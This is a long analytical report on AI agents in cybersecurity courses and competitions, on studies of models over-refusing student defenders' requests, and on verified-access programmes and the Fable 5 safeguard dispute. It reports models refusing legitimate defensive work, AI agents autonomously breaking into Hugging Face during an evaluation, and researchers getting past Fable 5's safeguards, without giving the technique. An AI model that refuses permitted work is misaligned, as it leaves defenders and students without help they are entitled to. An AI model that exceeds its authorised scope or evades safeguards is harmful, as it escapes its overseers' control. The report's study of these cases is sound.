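Human teams that solved nothing account for much of the 3.2. Only 441 of the 958 human teams (46%) completed a challenge, compared with 87 of the 120 AI teams (about 73%). Among teams that completed at least one, the solve rates were 16% and 27%, a ratio of 1.7. If we include the teams that solved nothing, the ratio becomes

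*(0.73 × 27%) / (0.46 × 16%) ≈ 2.7*

Some of those human teams may have looked briefly at a challenge or two and left. The rest of the difference probably comes from Hack The Box's method, which calculates a separate ratio for each challenge and then averages the ratios. A challenge that hardly anyone solved therefore counts as much as one that hundreds of teams solved.

SecurityBrief UK's headline, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), is misleading, because lower-ranked AI teams solved more challenges than lower-ranked human teams. They were worse only in speed. Hack The Box found them 12.5% slower and says they often got stuck in unproductive loops. The real difference in speed may be smaller because, as in the RAND trial, the times cover only those who finished. NeuroGrid's solve rates fit the RAND trial's limited evidence that AI helps weaker performers most.

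Hack The Box treats the results for all teams as evidence about people early in their careers and the results for the top 25% as evidence about people in mid-career, but the competition ranked teams only by their performance in the event and didn't measure experience. A low-ranked team could consist of experts who had little time to compete that weekend. Also, if the percentages apply within each group, the top 5% of AI teams is only six teams.

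It is also unclear how much the people in the AI teams contributed. Hack The Box says humans oversaw the agents. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an entrant's account, describes an agent that finished fifth in the AI competition with 38 of 45 flags. Its owner solved nothing by hand and mainly restarted it or prompted it to try something else. If many teams worked like this, NeuroGrid compared agents with people more than people with and without AI.

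Teams chose whether to bring an agent, and the AI competition offered $50,000 in AI credits to the top three, which would attract people serious about building agents. Hack The Box also sells training for both people and AI agents, and its report recommends more training. The counts of solved challenges are still useful. The report also warns of a "productivity illusion", in which beginners achieve more without becoming more skilled. That may be right, but the competition can't support it because it never tested anyone without their agent.

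### What courses now do

Some teachers have stopped trying to keep AI out. In spring 2026, Syracuse University held a competition in which 20 students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, could use assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They competed individually on ten challenges and were ranked by how many they solved and how fast. According to *When AI Enters the Arena* (Dunbar, 2026), the organiser, Endadul Hoque, wanted to see whether AI helps students think more deeply or "simply speeds up solutions". The ranking can't distinguish between the two because it rewards both equally. Hoque and a colleague, Farzana Rahman, are studying how the students used AI and whether it supported learning.

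Universities are also adding whole programmes. In October 2026 the news site Cybersecurity Dive reported in *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* (Geller, 2026) that courses and certificates in AI security were appearing across the United States, and that recent cases of AI models hacking on their own had strengthened the argument for them. The University of Arizona (2026) has introduced two degrees combining cybersecurity and AI. The US government is encouraging the trend through a scholarship scheme that pays tuition in exchange for government service. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, expects the scheme's new focus on AI to push universities to update what they teach.

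Slides from NIST (2026) describe how educators, government and industry drew up AI content for security programmes, which the US National Security Agency launched in 2025. They had six months for work that can take years to mature, and AI developed faster than they could write the material.

Much of the new teaching is about protecting AI systems rather than using AI to attack other systems. A workshop listed in EDUCAUSE's *AI Security for Higher Ed* (2026), for example, had university security staff carry out real attacks on language models and then put defences in place. A student could take a course like that without ever using an AI agent to attack a network. *Cybersecurity education in the AI era* (Geller, 2026) says that many of the weaknesses AI exploits are old, so the traditional basics are still worth teaching.

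### The case for supervised practice

The main argument for letting students attack with AI is that they will have to defend against people who do. Collier, in *AI Supporting Cybersecurity Curriculum*, argues that students must learn to use AI for defence because attackers already use it. That doesn't quite show that students should attack with it, since, as in the older dispute over writing malware in class, they could study attacks instead, in this case from recordings of an agent. But students who become penetration testers will direct such agents in their jobs, and they can't learn to do that from recordings alone.

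At Arizona State, 76% of the participants already used AI for problem-solving at least two or three times a week. If AI were banned, many of them would learn to use it on their own, while a teacher who permits it can at least point out when it is wrong. Security mentors are also scarce. The students valued the tutor mostly because it was always available, and a few because it was less intimidating than a teaching assistant.

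AI agents help people complete exercises, and students appreciate having help at any hour, but nobody has shown that students who practise attacks with AI become better defenders than those who practise without it.

### Losing basic skills

Joe Craton, a computer scientist quoted by GovTech, asks how much new learners should use AI tools "versus learning to do things themselves". A student who never struggles with an exercise may not develop the knowledge needed to notice when an agent has gone wrong. Such knowledge mattered in two earlier cases, where the bulk-mail operator in the Cisco Talos logs noticed the AI's mistake but the beginner in DFRLab's case missed ChatGPT's.

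Direct evidence that AI prevents people from acquiring such knowledge comes from outside security. Schachner and Wachter cite a study of people doing programming tasks that required a new skill. Those who used AI developed less of the skill and finished slightly faster, though the difference in speed could be due to chance. If the same applied to hacking exercises, students who used AI would learn less and save almost no time. But agents now save far more time on such exercises, and a tutor that refuses to give solutions may have quite different effects from an assistant that supplies them.

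In the survey at Arizona State, ten students worried that relying on the tutor would hold back their learning. Eleven said they had outgrown it, including one who no longer needed it for the exact form of commands. These are small numbers of self-reports, but the second group's answers suggest that students can need the help only temporarily.

Hack The Box predicts a future shortage of experienced staff if AI takes over the work juniors learn from. It found that AI teams had their biggest advantage on medium-difficulty challenges, which they solved at 3.9 times the human rate, and it argues that analysts develop judgement on problems like these. The forecast is reasonable, but it depends on employers' decisions as well as agents' abilities.

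Educators mostly reply that students need both. Alex Jones, who chairs Hoque's department at Syracuse, says the department emphasises fundamental knowledge while encouraging the use of AI, because the tools are only as effective as the people who operate them. That may no longer be entirely true in competitions, since an agent placed fifth in NeuroGrid. A more practical answer is to decide for each exercise whether students may use AI. Campus Technology's *Higher Education Can Protect Critical Thinking Without Banning AI* (2026) urges colleges to make clear when students may use AI, when they must do the work themselves and how they can demonstrate their thinking. A security course could require students to complete the first exercise of each kind unaided and allow agents after that.

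### Exercises that no longer measure ability

The best-supported objection is that a completed exercise is weak evidence of a student's ability. Agents solved even the harder challenges in RAND's retest. At Arizona State, where challenges counted for 80% of the grade, a student using a current agent could probably earn much of that 80% without understanding the material.

Competitions face the same problem. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Fifteen teams completed every challenge, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. The typical solve came 13.8 hours into the event, about half as long as two years earlier. AI may not explain these improvements, because the challenges and entrants also changed and agents submitted only 4.2% of the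 flags. But an employer who treated a high ranking as proof of skill would now need to ask which tools the team had used.

CSAW's organisers responded by requiring teams to submit complete conversation logs or records of what their agents did. A correct flag earned no credit if the record didn't show where it came from. In one rejected entry, a program went through several plausible steps and then printed a flag that somebody had typed into it. Over two years the organisers found eight invalid submissions.

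This rule catches copied answers, but it doesn't test understanding. A student can submit an agent's full, genuine record without being able to explain any of it. The RSA Conference advises instructors to ask students what AI got wrong. Those answers are harder to fake, although a student can ask a chatbot to write them too. An oral exam or a supervised test without AI would be more reliable, but both take staff time, which AI tutors are supposed to save.

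### Students who keep the tool

Calgary could wipe its laboratory's drives when the course ended, but a student who has learned to direct an agent can keep using one at home, and may also keep the software they built in class. In CSAW's beginner track, 29 people in 18 teams had five weeks and guided lessons to attempt five exercises, and all 18 teams submitted their own agents. Fourteen of the agents had what Xi and colleagues call safety guardrails. The examples they give, such as stopping an agent from reading the flag directly, prevent cheating in the exercise but wouldn't prevent anyone from using the agent to attack a real company.

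The danger the course adds depends on what the student could do without it. Most of an agent's ability comes from the model, and anyone can subscribe to a commercial agent. RAND's retest needed only simple prompts, which suggests that a student with bad intentions would gain little from lessons in prompting. Lessons in what to do when an agent gets stuck, or when a defender notices it, might help them much more.

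Trabelsi's finding that attack traffic rose after each practical class is still the best reason to take the risk seriously. No comparable study covers classes that use AI agents. The effect could be worse in those classes, because an agent can try many more things in an evening than a student can and may go beyond what the student intended.

A university can reduce this risk by giving students access to an agent through its own accounts, restricting the agent to practice machines and keeping the logs. CSAW already collects most of the records this would require, though it uses them for scoring. The university can close the accounts at the end of the term, but this approach doesn't restrict what students do with subscriptions they pay for themselves.

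## Refusals met by student defenders in a US competition

AI companies' safeguards can also hinder students who only defend. In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC), student teams protect live computer systems while professional red teams try to break in. Campbell, Kale and colleagues analysed 2,390 requests that defending students made to language models. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies data for training them, published the study, *Defensive Refusal Bias*, in March 2026.

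Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current models. The overall rate is almost the same as the plain average of the three, which suggests that each model handled about 800 requests. Campbell and colleagues don't say whether students chose a model or every request went to all three. If every request went to all three, there were only about 800 different requests, and the study's significance tests overstate the certainty of its results.

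### How the researchers counted refusals

A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't help", "I'm unable to" and "potentially malicious", and counted the response as a refusal if it contained any of them. It would therefore also have counted a helpful answer that told a student which files on a server were "potentially malicious".

Three of the authors checked 200 responses by hand. They classed 35% as refusals and the program classed 50%, with agreement on 80% of the responses. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but that doesn't follow. The program flagged half of the responses in this sample and only 12% in the full set, so the sample can't have been a simple random draw. If it consisted of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, the percentages imply that 35 of the flagged ones were not refusals and that 5 of the unflagged ones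 were. Applying those error rates to the full set gives

*291 × 0.65 + 2,099 × 0.05 ≈ 189 + 105 = 294 refusals*

The total hardly changes, because the false alarms and the missed refusals cancel out. But about a third of the responses counted as refusals would not actually be refusals, which matters a lot when comparing types of request.

Models in the study refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis. The malware figure is probably too high, since a good answer about malware is likely to contain the words "potentially malicious" and so could be miscounted as a refusal.

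The 43.8% refusal rate for hardening tasks is harder to explain away, but it may be based on very few requests. Seven refusals out of 16 would produce that rate, and the study's text gives no counts. Task category also predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the categories with the highest rates were small.

### Attack vocabulary

Campbell and colleagues searched the requests for 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload". Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of these words and 11.2% of the rest. The study calls the second group "semantically equivalent", but it includes every request without a listed word, whatever its subject.

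The published rates allow us to work out how many requests contained these words:

*share with attack words = (12.18% − 11.2%) / (30.5% − 11.2%) ≈ 5%*

The only whole numbers that fit all the rates are 36 refusals among 118 requests containing any of the listed words. The other 255 refusals, 88% of the total, came from requests with none of those words. If models had refused the 118 requests at the same rate as the rest, they would have refused about 13 instead of 36, and the total would have fallen from 291 to about 268. The words can therefore account for at most about 8% of the refusals, although Campbell and colleagues call them the dominant predictor.

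A later part of the same study supports this calculation. The researchers trained programs to predict which requests models would refuse and scored them by AUC, the probability that a program rates a randomly chosen refused request as riskier than a randomly chosen answered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For a single yes-or-no clue, the AUC is half of one plus half the difference between how often the clue appears in refused and in answered requests:

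*0.5 + (36/291 − 82/2,099) / 2 ≈ 0.54*

In the study, the attack words combined with statements of authorisation scored 0.572. Programs that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a whole request, scored 0.827.

Campbell and colleagues infer that models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones and do not reason about intent. The claim about resemblance is plausible, but the evidence does not establish that the models ignore intent. A request's embedding also reflects any purpose the student mentioned, so refusals by a model that did consider intent might be just as predictable from embeddings.

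### When students stated their authorisation

Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned being on a blue team or taking part in a competition, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that mentioning this may signal that a request is sensitive, or may resemble the false claims attackers make.

Students may also be more likely to explain themselves when a request sounds dangerous, so the higher rate may partly reflect how dangerous the requests sounded. The list of authorisation terms adds to the problem because it includes "pentest" and "CTF", which somebody asking for help with an attack exercise would use without trying to prove they had permission.

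The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, is for requests with both an attack word and a statement of authorisation. The other published rates imply that there were only ten such requests, of which models refused five. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%, so the estimate is very imprecise.

Students who mention that a task is homework may get less help from some newer models but not others. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same security tasks with and without an introduction that described them as a lab assignment. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with 53.4% of the safe requests without the introduction but only 37.0% with it. The percentages fit a drop from 39 to 27 requests out of 73, which is large enough to take seriously even though the researchers ran each request only once. The introduction made little difference for three of the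 other four models.

### Refusals by newer models

No single figure from 2026 replaces the 12.2%, because refusal rates now depend heavily on the type of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on capture-the-flag challenges and on a defensive exercise in investigating records of simulated attacks. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested agents on finding vulnerabilities. Saebo and colleagues requested an explanation of the flaw, a demonstration of it and a working attack for each of 430 pieces of vulnerable software. They classed all the explanations and the 157 least dangerous demonstrations as safe.

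| Source | Type of work | Model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassianik and colleagues | Investigating attack records | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 93 attempts |
| | | Claude Fable 5 | 5 of 93 attempts |
| | Capture the flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 attempts |
| | | Claude Fable 5 | 117 of 117 attempts |
| *MobileCybench* | Finding vulnerabilities | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 91 runs |
| | | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24 of 96 runs |
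| | | Claude Opus 5 | 42 of 99 runs |
| Saebo and colleagues | Safe requests about known flaws | Five commercial models | 28% to 62% |

Investigating attack records is the tested task closest to what NCCDC students do, and the results suggest that a student who uses these models to find out how an intruder got in would seldom meet a refusal. The same student would get almost no help from GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 with capture-the-flag challenges, which are harmless by design and a standard part of security courses.

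The five commercial models in the last row refused every risky request. Saebo and colleagues also tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These almost never refused and completed between 59% and 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. None of the ten models distinguished well between less dangerous and more dangerous demonstrations. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the less dangerous ones and 76% of the more dangerous ones.

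The source of the refusals may also have changed. In Saebo and colleagues' tests, 99.5% of the commercial models' refusals came from separate filters run by the AI companies, and the rest came from the models themselves. Campbell and colleagues' explanation concerns what models learn in training, so it may not apply to these filters. Companies can tighten or loosen a filter without retraining the model, so refusal rates can change overnight. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it acknowledged that a new filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

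### Whether refusals favour attackers

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage because attackers can use unrestricted tools. Their data can't establish this, because they sent the models no malicious requests and so have no refusal rate for attackers to compare with the 12.2% for defenders. A safeguard that refuses 12% of defenders' requests helps defenders if it also refuses 80% of attackers' requests, but hurts them if it refuses only 5%.

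In RMCBench, one of the collections that Young and Moody reviewed, eleven models refused 29% of malicious requests, more than twice the rate at which models refused the student defenders. This is the closest comparison from the period, but it is very rough because the two studies used different models, requests and ways of detecting refusals.

Safeguards do hinder some attackers, as forum members' complaints in 2024 and 2025 show. The argument that attackers are unhindered has become stronger since then, because the open models that Saebo and colleagues tested are capable and hardly ever refuse.

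It is also unclear whether refusals harmed the student teams. Campbell and colleagues write in their methods section that they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. A student whose request was refused could ask a teammate, search the web or do the job by hand. In the RAND trial, too, refusals made participants less efficient but were not shown to stop anyone.

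Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to do more damage to autonomous agents, which may fail as a result. Two studies from 2026 suggest that agents often do fail after a refusal, but that counting refusals overstates the loss. In *MobileCybench*, blocks occurred in 42 Opus 5 runs. They ended 31 of those runs, but the agent carried on in the others, and 7 of the 42 succeeded. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents on tightly restricted computers, recorded 73 safety blocks that ended an attempt. Seventy of these attempts counted as failures, but 19 of the 70 were at tasks that nobody could have completed under the rules, so the blocks prevented at most 51 successes.

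The best evidence of harm to defenders comes from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

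This was the sort of work on which Kassianik and colleagues found few refusals. The results may differ because Hugging Face's staff submitted large volumes of attack material, while the models in the exercise searched a public training dataset covering two simulated attacks. If so, defenders in a real emergency meet refusals more often than the exercise suggests.

The case still doesn't show that refusals help criminals. According to Saebo and colleagues, the intruders were OpenAI's agents, acting on their own during a security evaluation. Hugging Face had the equipment and skill to run a large model itself, which a student team or small charity may lack. The company advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

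Security vendors have drawn stronger conclusions. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models hamper the response to attacks while adversaries work without constraints. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing vendors to run open-weight models on their own machines. But most of the attackers in Cisco Talos's own prompt logs got what they wanted from mainstream tools, without needing an unrestricted model.

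### Judging a request by its content

In February 2026 Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of them from Irregular, published *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They proposed deciding which requests a model should refuse by rating the technical content of each request on five measures and ignoring the user's stated purpose. Security experts developed the measures by repeatedly looking for pairs of requests that got identical ratings but seemed to deserve different answers.

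After a class exercise, a student might give a model the traffic log from a practice network and ask which connections look like an intrusion and why. Linder and colleagues rate the defensive benefit of a very similar request as significant. The other ratings in the table are illustrative.

| Measure | What it rates | Scale | Student's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None to near-full automation | None or almost none |
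| Offensive risk | The harm to expect if the user is an attacker | Negligible to catastrophic | Low |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that a correct answer demonstrates | Non-expert to expert | Practitioner |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential | Significant |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users make such requests | Extremely rare to extremely common | Quite common |

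The model would explain past traffic, which would do almost nothing to help an attack. The explanation might reveal a weak machine to someone else, but the harm would be limited and easy to reverse. Finding an intrusion in a log takes some experience, and defenders do it routinely.

The ratings lead to a decision only once a company chooses a policy. Linder and colleagues give three example policies, all of which allow a request with these ratings. If the student also asked the model to write an attack for each weakness it found, the contribution would rise to "meaningful" and the risk perhaps to "medium". With the other ratings unchanged, the strictest policy would then refuse the request and the other two would still allow it.

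The student would get the same decision with or without mentioning homework. That is an advantage over the behaviour Saebo and colleagues observed in Opus 5.5, and it means an attacker gains nothing by inventing a good reason. The framework also requires a company to count what defenders lose when a model refuses. System hardening would get a high rating for defensive benefit, so a policy that refused 43.8% of such requests would be hard to justify. When a policy refuses something harmless, the company can see which rating caused the refusal.

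Linder and colleagues did not test whether a model that followed their framework would refuse fewer defenders or more attackers. They also do not settle how a company would rate millions of requests automatically. They describe ratings of expected frequency as highly subjective, and their experts disagreed about the expertise some tasks required.

Saebo and colleagues' study gives an idea of how much disagreement to expect. Three security experts rated the danger of demonstrations on a four-point scale, and any two of them gave the same score only 52.5% of the time. If experts agreed that often on each of five measures, independently of the others, two of them would give a request identical ratings on all five only about 4% of the time (0.525 to the power of 5). Many of the differences wouldn't change the decision, though, since the experts agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky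 in 82.4% of comparisons.

Even perfect ratings of single requests would miss an attack split into many innocent-looking parts. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and say companies also need to monitor users' activity over time. Such monitoring would also help students, since a term of requests about the same practice network looks quite different from sudden requests about a hospital's network.

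The framework's greatest weakness for teaching is that the same technical content can be harmless in a classroom and criminal elsewhere. An exercise attacking a practice machine would get poor ratings on several measures, even though nobody could be hurt. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should instead investigate the target before deciding whether to help. The agent would always help with obvious practice systems and always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems.

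This suits a capture-the-flag exercise much better, but most professional security work falls between the two groups, and there the agent would have to consider the context. Jones and colleagues concede that an agent can't reliably verify whether a user has permission to test a system. This is one reason AI companies have started to check who their users are.

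## Access to cyber-capable models for verified users

A developer that applies the same safeguards to everyone has to obstruct some defenders or help some attackers, and both harms grow as models improve. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began relaxing safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they had checked, an arrangement known as verified access.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI introduced its cybersecurity programme in February and then planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic went further in April and decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so much more capable than its predecessor. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing to look for flaws in their own software. The programmer Simon Willison, who could not use the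 model himself, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced capabilities. The 200 or so partners were at most 0.1% of that number, so Anthropic could not keep choosing partners by hand.

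### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* (July 2026) divides the requests that the company blocks by default into two categories. "Prohibited use", such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, has almost no defensive purpose and stays blocked even for verified users. "High-risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building attack tools, is open to verified users.

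In October, Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers and added its Mythos models to each. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the current rules.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
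| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | 25 | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access need government photo identification and have to describe their security work. Anthropic may also ask them for a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and attest that they have basic security controls, including a second proof of identity at sign-in.

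Red Team Access requires much more, including background checks. A company's own red team needs proof of the company's security programme, plus professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for the top tier.

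People on Claude's free plan can't join the programme at any tier. They can still use ordinary models to review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts, but Anthropic warned in an earlier version of the rules, from October, that its filters may interrupt malware analysis. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent, even in the top tier.

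### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, including malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development, and individuals can't apply for it.

An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't override a failed verification.

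Approval for Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra unless an organisation has Red. Anthropic is less restrictive. In April it offered Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, and by autumn an individual with a passport and a paid plan could apply to use a later Mythos model for defensive work.

### Where students and universities stand

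Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's eligibility rules mention students, teaching or coursework. Anthropic lists universities among the organisations that may apply. OpenAI has separate application routes for enterprises, governments and individuals, but doesn't say which one a university should use.

| Applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| University | May apply | Not mentioned |
| Lecturer | Not mentioned; may qualify through the university or as a researcher | Not mentioned; may qualify through an approved organisation or for Blue as an individual |
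| Student | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; individual applicants must be 18 |
| Self-taught learner | Not mentioned; may apply for Defense Access | Not mentioned; may apply for Blue |

Anthropic's examples of individual applicants are independent researchers, open-source maintainers, and people who hunt for flaws in return for rewards. All of them already do security work. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A beginner could apply to either company but would have little relevant work to list.

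In teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, uses a hypothetical college student to explain the safeguards on another model, Claude Fable 5. If the student asked for help finding vulnerabilities, Fable 5 would refuse and pass the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

### A class that analyses malware

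Suppose a lecturer wants 30 students to use Claude to work out what some old malware samples do. Malware analysis falls under Defense Access, the easiest tier to get. Anthropic tells members of an organisation not to apply separately, and separate applications would require 30 paid plans and 30 identity checks.

The university would therefore have to apply through an administrator of its Claude account. If it has an Enterprise plan, the administrator can limit access to the class. On a Team plan, every user on the account gets access.

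It is harder to say whether the students would be internal or external users. By default, approval covers only internal use, which Anthropic defines as security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. External use means work for customers, or a product that customers use. If students count as the university's own users, Defense Access probably covers the class, although an old virus is not obviously the university's "own code". If they count as customers, letting them prompt the model resembles what Anthropic calls an "unconstrained product", and Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for those.

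The first reading is more natural, since the students would use the university's accounts and nobody would be selling them a security service. But Anthropic can remove an organisation that serves customers without approval, so the lecturer should describe the class plainly in the application and get an answer before term starts. A cautious lecturer could instead run the analysis alone and give students the results to check, though the students wouldn't learn how to direct an analysis themselves.

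With OpenAI, the class would need Daybreak Blue and a model such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI allows organisations to give access only to approved internal users, which raises the same question about students.

A class that wrote malware, as Calgary's did, would need Red Team Access at Anthropic and would struggle to qualify. Anthropic grants this access only to members of a testing team named in the application. It also requires background checks and evidence of professional testing, which Calgary's enrolment checks and signed contracts would not replace. Even if the class qualified, Anthropic would still forbid ransomware.

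### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, but that Fable 5 routes riskier requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

Complaints began within a day. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said that the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*). The overblocking was partly deliberate. Anthropic later explained that it blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and that it had made this margin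 much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

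Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, show how to exploit a flaw. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the US could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter demanding that the order be reversed (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Among them was the chief executive of Sophos, which refused to hire Calgary's virus-writing students in 2003. The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Katie Moussouris, a signatory who had read the research, wrote that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is what defenders do every day.

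Anthropic's own tests support the signatories' factual claims. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but most of those models were public, so others could check it. CyberScoop reported that the order also left out a comparable OpenAI model. That omission is hard to explain if the concern was capability.

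The government's reasoning is stronger as a prediction. Friendly researchers had bypassed part of the safeguards within three days, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a "universal" bypass that unlocked a wide range of attacks. But Anthropic had already said this at launch, and the Amazon finding did little to make such a bypass more likely.

The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The security researchers who had complained on 10 June therefore got back a more restrictive model.

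Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. It would rate how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it, and how easily they could find it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work.

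### Nationality rules and international classes

Export controls can apply in a classroom. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns companies about "deemed exports", which can occur when foreign nationals on their staff use a controlled model, even indirectly. A US university would face a similar problem if it gave foreign students such a model.

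If a share *f* of students are foreign nationals and chance decides who takes which course, the probability that a class of *n* includes at least one is

*1 − (1 − f)^n*

At a university where 5% of students are foreign nationals, about 79% of classes of 30 would include at least one, and at 20%, nearly all would. The lecturer of such a class would have to exclude students by nationality, give them a weaker model for the same assessed work, or drop the model for everyone. At universities outside the United States, the order would have shut out almost the whole class.

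The controls lasted 18 days in June, so they probably disrupted few courses. Similar controls in October could leave a lecturer without the model that half the exercises depended on. Neither company's published rules for individuals exclude anyone by nationality, but location matters. When assessing organisations, Anthropic considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model or compel access to it. A university could fail the assessment on those grounds even if it ran its course well.

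In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire, a former White House adviser who teaches at Georgia Tech, compares the order restricting the model to US limits on exporting encryption in the early 1990s, which the government later loosened. He also thought the order was really meant to block everyone, including Americans. If so, the government used nationality only because it was the legal tool available, and a future government could use it again.

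### Accountability and false claims

The main argument for verification is that it makes users accountable. An attacker banned by Anthropic can open another account with a new email address, but getting a new passport is much harder. Keeping records also lets a company investigate what a user did, which it can't do when someone runs a model on their own computer.

Verification also lets a company offer defenders capabilities that it would not release to everyone. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one release, according to Scientific American. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had found 22 security-sensitive bugs. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a gap that large suggests that access to the better model matters.

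An identity check does not establish what a user intends. The former security intern in Anthropic's espionage case could have written a convincing account of legitimate work. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and says they work in combination with its other safeguards. It has also had to remove some individuals' access to Blue after a technical fault in its verification process.

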